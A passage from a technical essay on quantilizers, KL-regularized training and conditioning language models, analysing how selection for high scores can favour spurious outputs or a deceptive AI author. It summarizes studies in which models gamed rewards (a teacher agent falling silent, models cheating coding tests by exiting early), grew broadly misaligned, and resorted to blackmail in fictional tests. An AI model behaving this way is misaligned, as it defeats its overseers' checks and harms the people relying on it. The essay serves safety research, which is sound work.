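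Bounding the error can also take many labelled outputs. If scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, a standard 95% bound from 1,000 labelled outputs leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04 in k, which becomes 0.4 when divided by q = 0.1. Reducing the uncertainty in k to 0.005 takes about 60,000 labelled outputs. Without a limit on the size of errors, no such bound is available, and a designer who used the sample average instead could be badly misled. In the running example, 1,000 outputs would almost certainly include no exploit, so the measured error would be zero. The formula would then give the smallest possible q, which returns the exploit every time.

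## Estimation errors in a learned base distribution

A designer who knew the score's error exactly would still depend on the base distribution. A language model only approximates the trusted demonstrators it imitates, so limiting harm relative to the model may not limit it relative to the demonstrators.

### From the model back to the demonstrators

Let τ(x) be the probability that the trusted demonstrators produce output x, and p(x) the probability that the model does. Relative to the demonstrators, selection changes an output's probability by two factors:

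π(x)/τ(x) = [π(x)/p(x)] × [p(x)/τ(x)].

A quantilizer keeps the first factor at or below 1/q but has no effect on the second. If the model never makes an output more than M times as likely as the demonstrators do, then

E_π[C] ≤ (M/q) × E_τ[C].

Suppose, as before, that careful people produce the exploit once in a million tries, and that a model of them produces it once in 100,000, so M is 10. A 0.1-quantilizer over the model has an expected hidden cost of 100, compared with 10 for the same quantilizer over the people. If the model sometimes produces an output that the people never would, M is infinite, and the people's low expected cost no longer limits the quantilizer's.

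Overstating the probability of harmless outputs, such as ones with spelling mistakes, adds no hidden cost, even if the estimate is a thousand times too high. But a designer who can't list the harmful outputs can't check only those, so the guarantee needs M to be small for every output. Understating an output's probability never weakens the bound, though it can keep good outputs from being selected.

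### What ordinary training penalizes

Developers usually fit such models by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model to give the demonstrators' recorded outputs as much probability as possible. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimizing KL(τ‖p), an average over the demonstrators' outputs. An output they never produce affects this average only by taking probability away from the outputs they do produce.

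Suppose a model copies its demonstrators perfectly 99.9% of the time and does something they would never do the other 0.1%. Its KL(τ‖p) is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. For a text of 500 tokens, that is two millionths of a nat per token, far too little to notice during training. If the model instead made a behaviour that demonstrators show 0.1% of the time a million times too rare, KL(τ‖p) would be about 13 times as large, and if it left that behaviour out entirely, KL(τ‖p) would be infinite. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖τ), is infinite for the model with the spurious 0.1%.

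Estimators often deliberately give some probability to unseen behaviour, so that a behaviour observed for the first time doesn't have probability zero. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses an imitator that mixes the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution over all actions. After N observations of a situation with A possible actions, the uniform part has weight A/(N + A). With ten actions and 990 observations, that weight is 1%, so each action the demonstrators never took gets a probability of 0.1%. Reducing this to one in a million would take about a million observations of the same situation.

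The paper bounds KL(p‖τ), the direction that matters here, whereas the earlier theory it cites bounded KL(τ‖p). But one step of the paper's proof includes the divergence of the uniform distribution from the demonstrators' distribution, and that divergence is infinite if there is any action the demonstrators would never take.

A KL penalty during later training doesn't correct the model's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the penalty depends on the policy and its reference model, not on which answers are correct. The penalty therefore treats a spurious output the same as a genuine one to which the model assigns the same probability.

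### How selection multiplies a small error

Suppose a fraction ε of the model's output is spurious and scores higher than everything else. A quantilizer fills its top fraction q with these outputs first, so their share after selection is ε/q, or 100% if ε is larger than q. The table shows this share for ε = 0.1%, along with the share under best-of-n, where n = 1/q.

| Fraction kept, q | Spurious share, quantilizer | Spurious share, best-of-n |
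|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 63% |

Every row is consistent with the quantilizer's cost bound, which applies to the model. In practice, ε limits how small q can usefully be. To keep the spurious share at 1% with q = 1%, ε must be at most one in 10,000. Checking that would mean reading tens of thousands of outputs and recognizing the spurious ones.

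Threshold conditioning can be worse on hard tasks. Suppose one in a thousand draws is spurious and always passes, while a genuine output passes only once in a million draws. Then 99.9% of the passing outputs are spurious. A KL budget of 2.30 nats would limit the spurious share to at most 43% (see the earlier table for one-in-a-thousand events).

These figures assume that the model's errors score well, but many would not. If the errors are mostly garbled text, selection removes them, and the selected outputs resemble the demonstrators' more closely than the model's original outputs did. The dangerous errors are those that get high scores because of flaws in the scoring, including any that arise because the model attributes high scores to a dangerous author.

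### Small divergences that don't add up

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives a reason to expect high-scoring errors even from an ideal learner. It starts by noting that KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. A policy can be close to the model, and the model close to the demonstrators, without the policy being close to the demonstrators.

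Suppose the demonstrators never take some action and the model takes it 0.1% of the time. If the policy is an exact copy of the model, its KL divergence from the model is zero, and the demonstrators' divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. Yet the policy's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Making the action rarer in the model brings the demonstrators' divergence from the model as close to zero as required, but the policy's divergence from the demonstrators stays infinite.

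### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

The paper's main theorem concerns a long sequence of actions and observations. Trusted people take the first actions, and a Bayesian imitator then predicts how they would continue. The imitator's hypotheses are all the computable ways of behaving. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long starts with weight 2^−L, so simpler behaviours get more weight. This ideal form of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to carry out exactly on a real computer. A reinforcement learner then maximizes a score while keeping its lifetime KL divergence from the imitator within a limit.

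Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E happens, some policy can come as close as desired to the highest achievable score, with a KL divergence from the imitator of less than Δ bits, where

Δ = K(score) + K(E) + K(target) + d.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The "target" is a number that combines the desired score with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through plans. (The paper divides Δ by log 2, which gives a looser limit.)

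The proof pairs every hypothesis about the demonstrators with a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then maximizes the score. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before then changes their relative weight. When E happens, the twins therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. A policy that follows the twins makes no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, which keeps its KL divergence from the imitator below Δ bits.

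An imitator trained on today's office workers has no data on how they will work in 2050. The hypothesis "they work normally until 2050 and then do whatever earns the most reward" is silly, but it fits all the data and takes few words to state. An agent could imitate ordinary office work until 2050, using none of its KL budget, and use the budget then.

More data helps very little. The number of trusted actions the imitator has seen affects the limit only because simple events gradually stop being unprecedented. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

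The paper calls d small but gives no figure for Δ. Suppose Δ is 100 bits, or 69 nats. An agent allowed 0.001 nats per decision can use 1,000 nats over a million decisions, far more than the switch requires. A quantilizer over whole lifetimes would do much better. If the twins' weight is near its minimum of 2^−100, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise the chance of following them to at most ten times that weight. But quantilizing whole lifetimes is hardly practical, and an agent that quantilizes each step separately loses this protection.

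The theorem shows that a bad policy fits within the budget, but training might never find it. The paper also assumes that near-maximal scores are dangerous, and supports this with earlier work on faulty rewards and power-seeking. It treats Solomonoff induction as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning, so it predicts that the problem will grow as real models reason more carefully. That is plausible, but a neural network doesn't necessarily weight silly hypotheses by the length of their programs.

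### The silent teacher

The paper also tests part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received these ratings as its reward. This reward is an imperfect measure of good teaching, since positive replies may be a good sign in ordinary lessons but a teacher shouldn't maximize them above all else.

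The KL limit used the same base model as its reference. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered. They then designed a policy that couldn't exceed a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few lines. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same switch in spacing and had moderate success.

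GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts. It preferred the transcripts of the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed halved the budget per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low KL divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation will look normal.

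The experiment shows that a one-off penalty can push a language model into a simple and undesirable pattern. It involved no unprecedented event, and the paper concedes that high reward isn't what makes silence simple, so the claimed link between high scores and short programs remains untested. There were also only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

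Whether the base model overstates silence is uncertain too. The paper argues that it is implausible for a teacher to keep replying with nothing in even one in 22,000 (about e^10) training conversations. But that figure applies to an agent that is always silent and has a budget of 10 nats. An agent that is silent in half its conversations could stay within 10 nats of a base model that is silent in only one in two billion. With 20 nats, an agent could always be silent even if the base probability of silence were one in 485 million. Much of the bad behaviour could therefore have come from a faulty reward and a large budget, without any error in the base model.

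The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* in 2025 with its main claims unchanged.

### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is an imitator designed to underestimate probabilities, based on the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrators by current weight. It treats a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a demonstrator to choose the action.

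The table shows an invented case with three plausible hypotheses.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average of the three | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Alternative | 30% | 39% | 34.9% | 34.6% | 30% |
| Exploit | 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.37% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

If the exploit has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 1% over the average returns it 37% of the time. The same quantilizer over the pessimistic imitator never returns it, because one plausible hypothesis assigns it zero probability.

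The guarantee requires the true description of the demonstrators, τ, to be among the plausible hypotheses. The imitator's probability ν(x) is then never above τ(x), since it is a minimum over a set that contains τ. For any policy π, the log ratio ln[π(x)/ν(x)] is therefore at least ln[π(x)/τ(x)], and averaging gives

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

So a policy within a given budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrators. The paper proves this for KL divergence, but the inequality also works for quantilizers. If π(x) is at most ν(x)/q, it is also at most τ(x)/q, so M is 1 and the original cost bound applies to the actions the agent chooses itself. The KL version still has the weakness described earlier for things the demonstrators do very rarely.

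Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%. A smaller α is safer but admits more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

The requests do become rarer, because the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³ for A possible actions. With the same numbers and ten actions, however, this limit is about 2 × 10^35, which would allow a request at every step for about that many steps.

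In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than that. It learned how a travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses that included the true description by construction. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in about 4% of the cases where a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

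Asking the demonstrator to act can also change the course of a long run. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the chance that the demonstrator then takes an action adds to the chance that the imitator takes it, so the action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as if the demonstrator had always acted. With θ at 10%, that factor could compound to about 14,000 over 100 steps. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of any bad event over a whole run, but the bound shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. With the numbers above, it gives no useful limit for a one-in-a-million accident.

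Nobody knew how to build a practical version when the two papers appeared. Computing the minimum requires a list of all the plausible hypotheses, but a language model supplies only one set of probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that an ensemble of models might be a step towards a practical version. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Real people may not match any hypothesis exactly, either. Cohen and colleagues think a close approximation might be enough, but they do not prove this.

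Staying close to people also limits what the agent can achieve. LessWrong readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* disagreed about how much this matters. One objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, which requires a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that wherever past rewards are a reliable guide to future ones, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader thought that rewards generalize further, since someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have tried the steps towards it. The paper presents somewhat superhuman, non-catastrophic performance as a hope, and says it has no route to the best possible performance.

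Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier, and suggested penalizing unusual behaviour at several scales, for example in a summary of the conversation as well as in its tokens. A summary such as "the teacher never answers" might be improbable even when each empty line is likely. The commenter wasn't sure that a model would give such summaries a low probability.

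### Later methods that abstain or ask

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a practical relative of the pessimistic imitator. They combine k models, of which they assume that at least s are safe without knowing which ones. In each round, the program draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

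If the program accepts no output in R rounds, it returns nothing. Suppose one of three models always returns a particular harmful output, which the other two would produce once in a million tries. With s = 2, the program accepts that output about three times in a million.

In each round, the chance of returning an output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safe models. Over R rounds, the chance of harm is therefore at most R times the safe models' average chance of harm. If a quantilizer then picked from the top fraction q of the program's results, with empty results ranked last, the chance of harm would be at most R/q times that average.

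The method needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance that the program returns nothing after ten rounds is at most 35%. For long texts, the overlap can be exponentially small.

In one test, one of three image sources hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. The program never returned such a picture for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it always returned a picture. This was an easy case, because the other two sources were the same model. The guarantee also limits risk only relative to the safe models, so it doesn't remove an error they share. If they all learned to produce the exploit 0.1% of the time from the same flawed data, the program could produce it up to R times as often.

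*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and using them to identify and exclude models that are unsafe for a particular task.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either consult a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, however, the paper's agent can ask less and less often while becoming nearly as safe as the mentor. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts on its own in situations that resemble ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

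*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that moves to a new environment. The imitator has full demonstrations from the old environment, but from the new one it has only recordings of the situations the expert encountered, without the expert's actions. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and checks it against a small set of "validators", other policies that fit them equally well. If the expert is deterministic, the imitator stops at the first disagreement.

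The proof that a few validators are enough uses symmetry. If a designer draws K validators and one more policy at random from the same distribution, that policy is the first to disagree with probability at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators. A game-theoretic argument extends this to any policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own. The algorithm reduces to a standard learning problem, so it is more practical than an imitator that considers every program. It assumes that stopping is safe, and its guarantee covers only imitation, not a further step that selects for a high score.

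In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent itself cautious. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very large loss is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Like the pessimistic imitator, this is a theoretical Bayesian design. None of these methods guarantees that a single language model will never overestimate the probability that its demonstrators would take an action.

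### Models that are too narrow

A learned base distribution can also be overconfident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to recorded movements of simulated robots. The networks predicted an average action and a variance for each situation. The variance should grow in situations unlike the recorded ones, but it shrank towards zero, and shrank further as training continued.

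If the model assigns low variance to a guess, a KL penalty then forces the agent to copy it. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². If the agent's mean action differs from the model's by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats at σ = 0.1 and 1,250 nats at σ = 0.01. The training gradients also grow as 1/σ². When Rudner and colleagues kept the model's mean actions fixed and lowered only its variance, the penalty and gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or slowed.

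Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, because the variance still failed to grow in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, they gave every model the same average actions and changed only the variances. The agent succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process's variances, but its success rate never rose above about 20% with variances from neural networks, including ensembles.

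This remedy suits a robot that can safely practise in simulation. Where actions can do hidden harm, a wider model brings back the earlier problem, because in an unfamiliar situation it gives some probability to actions that no demonstrator would take. A narrow model isn't safe either. If it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong action, it greatly overstates how likely that action is, and M can be as large as for a model that is too broad. It also makes good alternatives so unlikely that a quantilizer almost never chooses them.

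Asking for help avoids both errors, but only if the system detects that its situation is unfamiliar. Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles didn't fully prevent the collapse in variance, which suggests they may approximate the pessimistic imitator poorly. Separately trained networks can confidently predict the same wrong action where none of them has data, and an imitator that asks only when its networks disagree would then act without asking.

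## What a learned world model infers from a high score

A model can predict the world's texts perfectly and still return something dangerous when a user asks for an excellent one. Conditioning on an excellent result favors whatever would best explain it. A report of a miracle drug might come from a brilliant laboratory, fraud, or a mix-up in the data. The model in the previous section was unsafe because it misjudged its demonstrators, but even an accurate model can be unsafe because not everyone who produces excellent results is a careful expert.

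### Competing explanations of success

Suppose one author in 10,000 is a deceptive AI whose texts always pass a quality bar. All the other authors are honest people, who pass with probability h. By Bayes' rule, the AI's share of the passing texts is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999h).

| Chance that a person passes, h | Overall pass rate, q | AI's share of passing texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
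| 0.001 | 0.11% | 9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.011% | 91% |

The AI is equally rare in every row, but as the bar rises, a pass is less likely to have come from an honest person. A pass is equally likely to have come from an honest person or the AI when h is about one in 10,000, which is the AI's frequency.

The quantilizer's cost bound holds throughout. In the last row, selection makes the AI's texts exactly 1/q times as likely, which is about 9,000 times. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because one author in 10,000 really is a deceptive AI.

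A high score can also have more mundane explanations, such as fraud. If ten texts in 10,000 are fraudulent and half of those pass however high the bar is, then at the highest bar fraud accounts for 82% of the passing texts, the AI for 16% and honest work for less than 2%. Each explanation's share is proportional to how common it is times how often it leads to a pass, so a common form of cheating can account for far more of the passing texts than a rare and more dangerous one.

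Conditioning is still much milder than maximizing. The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* points out that conditioning favors likely outcomes over optimal ones, so asking for a lot of paperclips produces an outcome in which someone buys them at a shop. This holds only while a high score has an ordinary explanation.

### Jermyn's argument about quantilizers

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn applies this reasoning to a quantilizer built from a language model. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish a task, and the model writes that person's plan. Drawing one plan is about as safe as asking for one from a random good person, or from someone who wrongly thinks they are good. Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt improves the plans but also makes the person more able to do harm. A gifted biologist might invent something valuable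 that also makes engineered pandemics easier.

The best of many sampled plans might come from the same biologist on the best day of their career, a biologist more able than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generator to the extent that it is more powerful.

The example above supports this. With h = 0.1, selection multiplies both the success rate and the AI's share by ten, from 10% to 100% and from 0.01% to 0.1%. The ratio of AI texts to human texts among the successes is about 0.0001/h with or without a quantilizer. Removing the failures from the generator's raw outputs by hand would leave the same mixture.

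This is compatible with the commenter's earlier reply that quantilizers were meant only as a safer alternative to maximizers. If the AI's texts outscore everyone else's, a maximizer always returns one of them, while the quantilizer with h = 0.1 does so once in a thousand times. The commenter considered an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and filtering.

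### Careful conditioning

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" (the procedures that collected its training text) will record. Given an observation, the model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced it, then predicts what else would follow from those states.

A user can condition only on observations, not on the facts behind them. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they labeled the document as a technical report from a research organization, it appeared to attempt a solution. The label led the model to predict a different kind of document, but such a document can claim to solve the problem without solving it.

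Chess illustrates how the most likely author can change over time. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Exceptionally strong research could likewise become more likely to come from an AI than from a person. A model could infer that the author is a dangerous AI without having seen any text by one, as long as it gives some probability to such an AI existing. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to be a problem, since even a person doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write is a bad source of advice.

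Conditioning is fairly safe if dangerous AIs are unlikely, but in that case the world is fairly safe without it too. When dangerous AIs are likely, conditioning tends to return their work. Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to avoid this problem.

| Proposed remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful tasks have such proofs, and the checker may have flaws |
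| Condition on events that delay AI, such as the loss of chip factories | An AI that already exists could fake the evidence |
| Train only on older text | The model has less data and fewer useful conditions to draw on |
| Condition on developers using safe methods | Someone must already know which methods are safe |
| Ask the model what to condition on | The answer may itself be a prediction of an AI's answer |
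| Split the task into short, separate pieces | Some work needs a long chain of steps |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may slip through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Ask for less | Results beyond human ability stay out of reach |

The second remedy can backfire. In the case where people pass with probability 0.001 and the AI's share is 9%, suppose the user adds a news report of a disaster at the world's chip factories, which has a probability of 1%. Honest people now satisfy the whole condition only once in 100,000 cases, but an AI that can forge news reports satisfies it every time, so its share rises to 91%. The condition rules out AIs that developers would have built after the disaster, but it can't rule out one that already existed.

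Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor. Once a condition is less likely than the existence of an AI that could fake it, that AI is the most likely author. These probabilities are the model's, and the user may not know them. For example, a user might consider nuclear war a plausible premise, while the model assigns it a far lower probability than a hidden superintelligence.

Splitting the task has the opposite effect, because each request stays ordinary. Suppose people achieve a result once in 100,000 attempts, and it consists of five independent pieces that they each achieve one time in ten. The chance that an AI produced the result is 91% if the user asks for it whole, but the chance that an AI produced any of the pieces is only about 0.5% if the user asks for them separately. This works only if the user doesn't feed one piece into the request for the next, since a year of research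 appearing overnight is itself a sign that something strange has happened. Thousands of separate requests would also make at least one dangerous answer likely, unless the same facts about the world make all of the answers safe or all of them dangerous.

Asking for less is the remedy most like a quantilizer with a moderate q. The designer tries a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, measures the results and stops when they no longer improve. Asking for more would make an AI author more likely without improving the work. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could match what a group of very capable people could do in, say, five years, but they don't expect it to work safely beyond that. These last two remedies seem the most promising because they avoid improbable conditions. The others mostly add new premises that the model might explain in unwelcome ways.

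### What a reward leaves unspecified

Reinforcement learning imposes a condition through rewards rather than through the words of a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure when training on human feedback amounts to conditioning, and they warn that it could accidentally impose an unlikely condition.

The ambiguity remains even when a KL penalty makes the optimum an exact Bayesian posterior. Tilting multiplies the weight of each possible author by the average of exp(R/β) over that author's texts. A helpful assistant and one that only pretends to be helpful may write equally well-rated texts during training. Their relative odds then stay the same as in the base model, even though the two could behave very differently on tasks outside training.

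Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, deliberately trained a language model on behaviour that two motives could explain. They invented a job in which a dispatcher chooses ships for trading runs, and first trained versions of the model on 190 million tokens of documents about it. One version's documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another's described dispatchers who maximize profit. Both versions then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined which motive each version adopted as the explanation for the same behaviour.

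Replacing 164 of the examples with conflicts in which profit won reduced the first model's charter-following from 90% to 13%. Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that the documents' influence is fragile, but Bayes' rule would also predict a reversal. If a charter-follower chose profit in one conflict out of ten, and a profit-maximizer always did, 164 such choices would favor the profit-maximizer explanation by 10¹⁶⁴ to one. More oddly, the model kept endorsing the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its motives may not reveal which condition its training imposed.

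*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found another gap between test results and behaviour. Training misaligned models on harmless conversations made them look better on standard tests, but a system prompt about coding still brought out misaligned answers. The models may have learned a rule closer to "behave well outside coding" than to "behave well".

### Asking for a score that nobody has reached

The conditions discussed so far all have some probability under the base distribution, but the returns requested from decision transformers often have none. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that the initial target is generally set above the highest theoretically possible return, in the hope of drawing out better behaviour. Users have reason to aim high because a low target can lead the model to imitate mediocre runs, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out.

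No recorded run meets an impossible target, so the formula for the conditional distribution divides zero by zero, and the network can only extrapolate. There is no fraction q to give a cap of 1/q, and there are no real runs from which a designer could estimate average harm.

A request for an impossibly high score may get ordinary good play instead of a brilliant new strategy. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) tested whether decision transformers could find better actions in a given situation than those in their data, and found this ability limited. This limits how much a user can gain from such a request, but the request can still do harm, since a model that extrapolates poorly can also choose actions worse than any in its data.

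An extreme request to a language model usually has some explanation, though it may not be the one the user wanted. The text might be fiction, an April Fools' joke or a prompt someone wrote to get an answer out of a model. When asked for an article from 2050, a model may produce what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2050, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did this. This mostly makes the output less useful, but it also means the user isn't sampling the best articles of 2050, just as the decision transformer isn't sampling its best runs.

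A designer can avoid the problem for numerical scores by refusing any target t that too few recorded runs have reached. If at least 100 of 10,000 runs must score t or higher, the fraction meeting the threshold can't fall below 1%.

### Training on flawed successes

Recent experiments test whether suspicious successes change the character that a model portrays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to portray many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example makes the assistant more like a character who would give the answer in that example. The paper uses this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces broadly bad behaviour. For example, models trained to write insecure code for users who asked for ordinary code have expressed a desire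 to harm people.

On this account, an innocent reason for the fault should prevent the effect. Suppose a benign assistant writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each unrequested example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user requests insecure code and both kinds of assistant would provide it, the example leaves the odds unchanged.

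Developers call this technique inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) added requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts in four settings. The models learned less of that behaviour and kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection. This fits the calculation, since an answer that the prompt makes likely reveals little about its author. A separate 2025 paper with the same main title used a single added system prompt to reduce unwanted side effects of training.

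*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the closest test of the argument about success. It used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, including chances to blackmail someone and frame a colleague. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become more misaligned in those scenarios.

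Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model an innocent explanation for cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to endorse this view, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment.

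A simple Bayesian account would have predicted that the documents, like the prompt, would provide protection. The experiment still supports the main worry, that rewarding successes can favor the character of a cheat. It retrained the model, though, whereas quantilization selects among a fixed model's outputs. A direct test of the argument would raise the score threshold step by step on a fixed model and measure how the likely author changes, but none of these studies did this.

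### Text about AI and the starting odds

Other studies change how models expect an AI to behave before any selection begins. They concern the argument's starting odds, which are one in 10,000 in the example, and not how a high score changes those odds.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI, then gave each model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

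| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% extra text on misaligned AIs | 51% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AIs | 9% |

After the same further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs. Extra text about misaligned AIs made no difference on a second set of questions, and after further training the model given that text did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent emergent misalignment with this method, and Jose and Stastny later failed with theirs.

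*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. It concludes that safety training had covered too few situations of this kind, so the models fell back on what their earlier training text suggested an AI would do. In one such test, the models misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

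AI Futures Project's *against misalignment as self fulfilling* predicts that such text will have less influence as developers devote more of their computation to later training. It acknowledges that no formal argument links a training stage's share of computation to its share of influence over a model's values.

The dispatcher experiments give this view some support. When Baines and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points in one model. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

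## Training toward the target and selecting repeatedly

Perfect training would produce the tilted or conditional distribution. Actual training adjusts a network's weights to make high-scoring samples more likely, and it usually stops before the network converges. The resulting distribution can differ from the ideal one in both its variety and its density ratios. Developers can also train a model on its best outputs and then select again from the new model's outputs, in which case the density ratios from successive rounds multiply.

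### Why trained models lose variety

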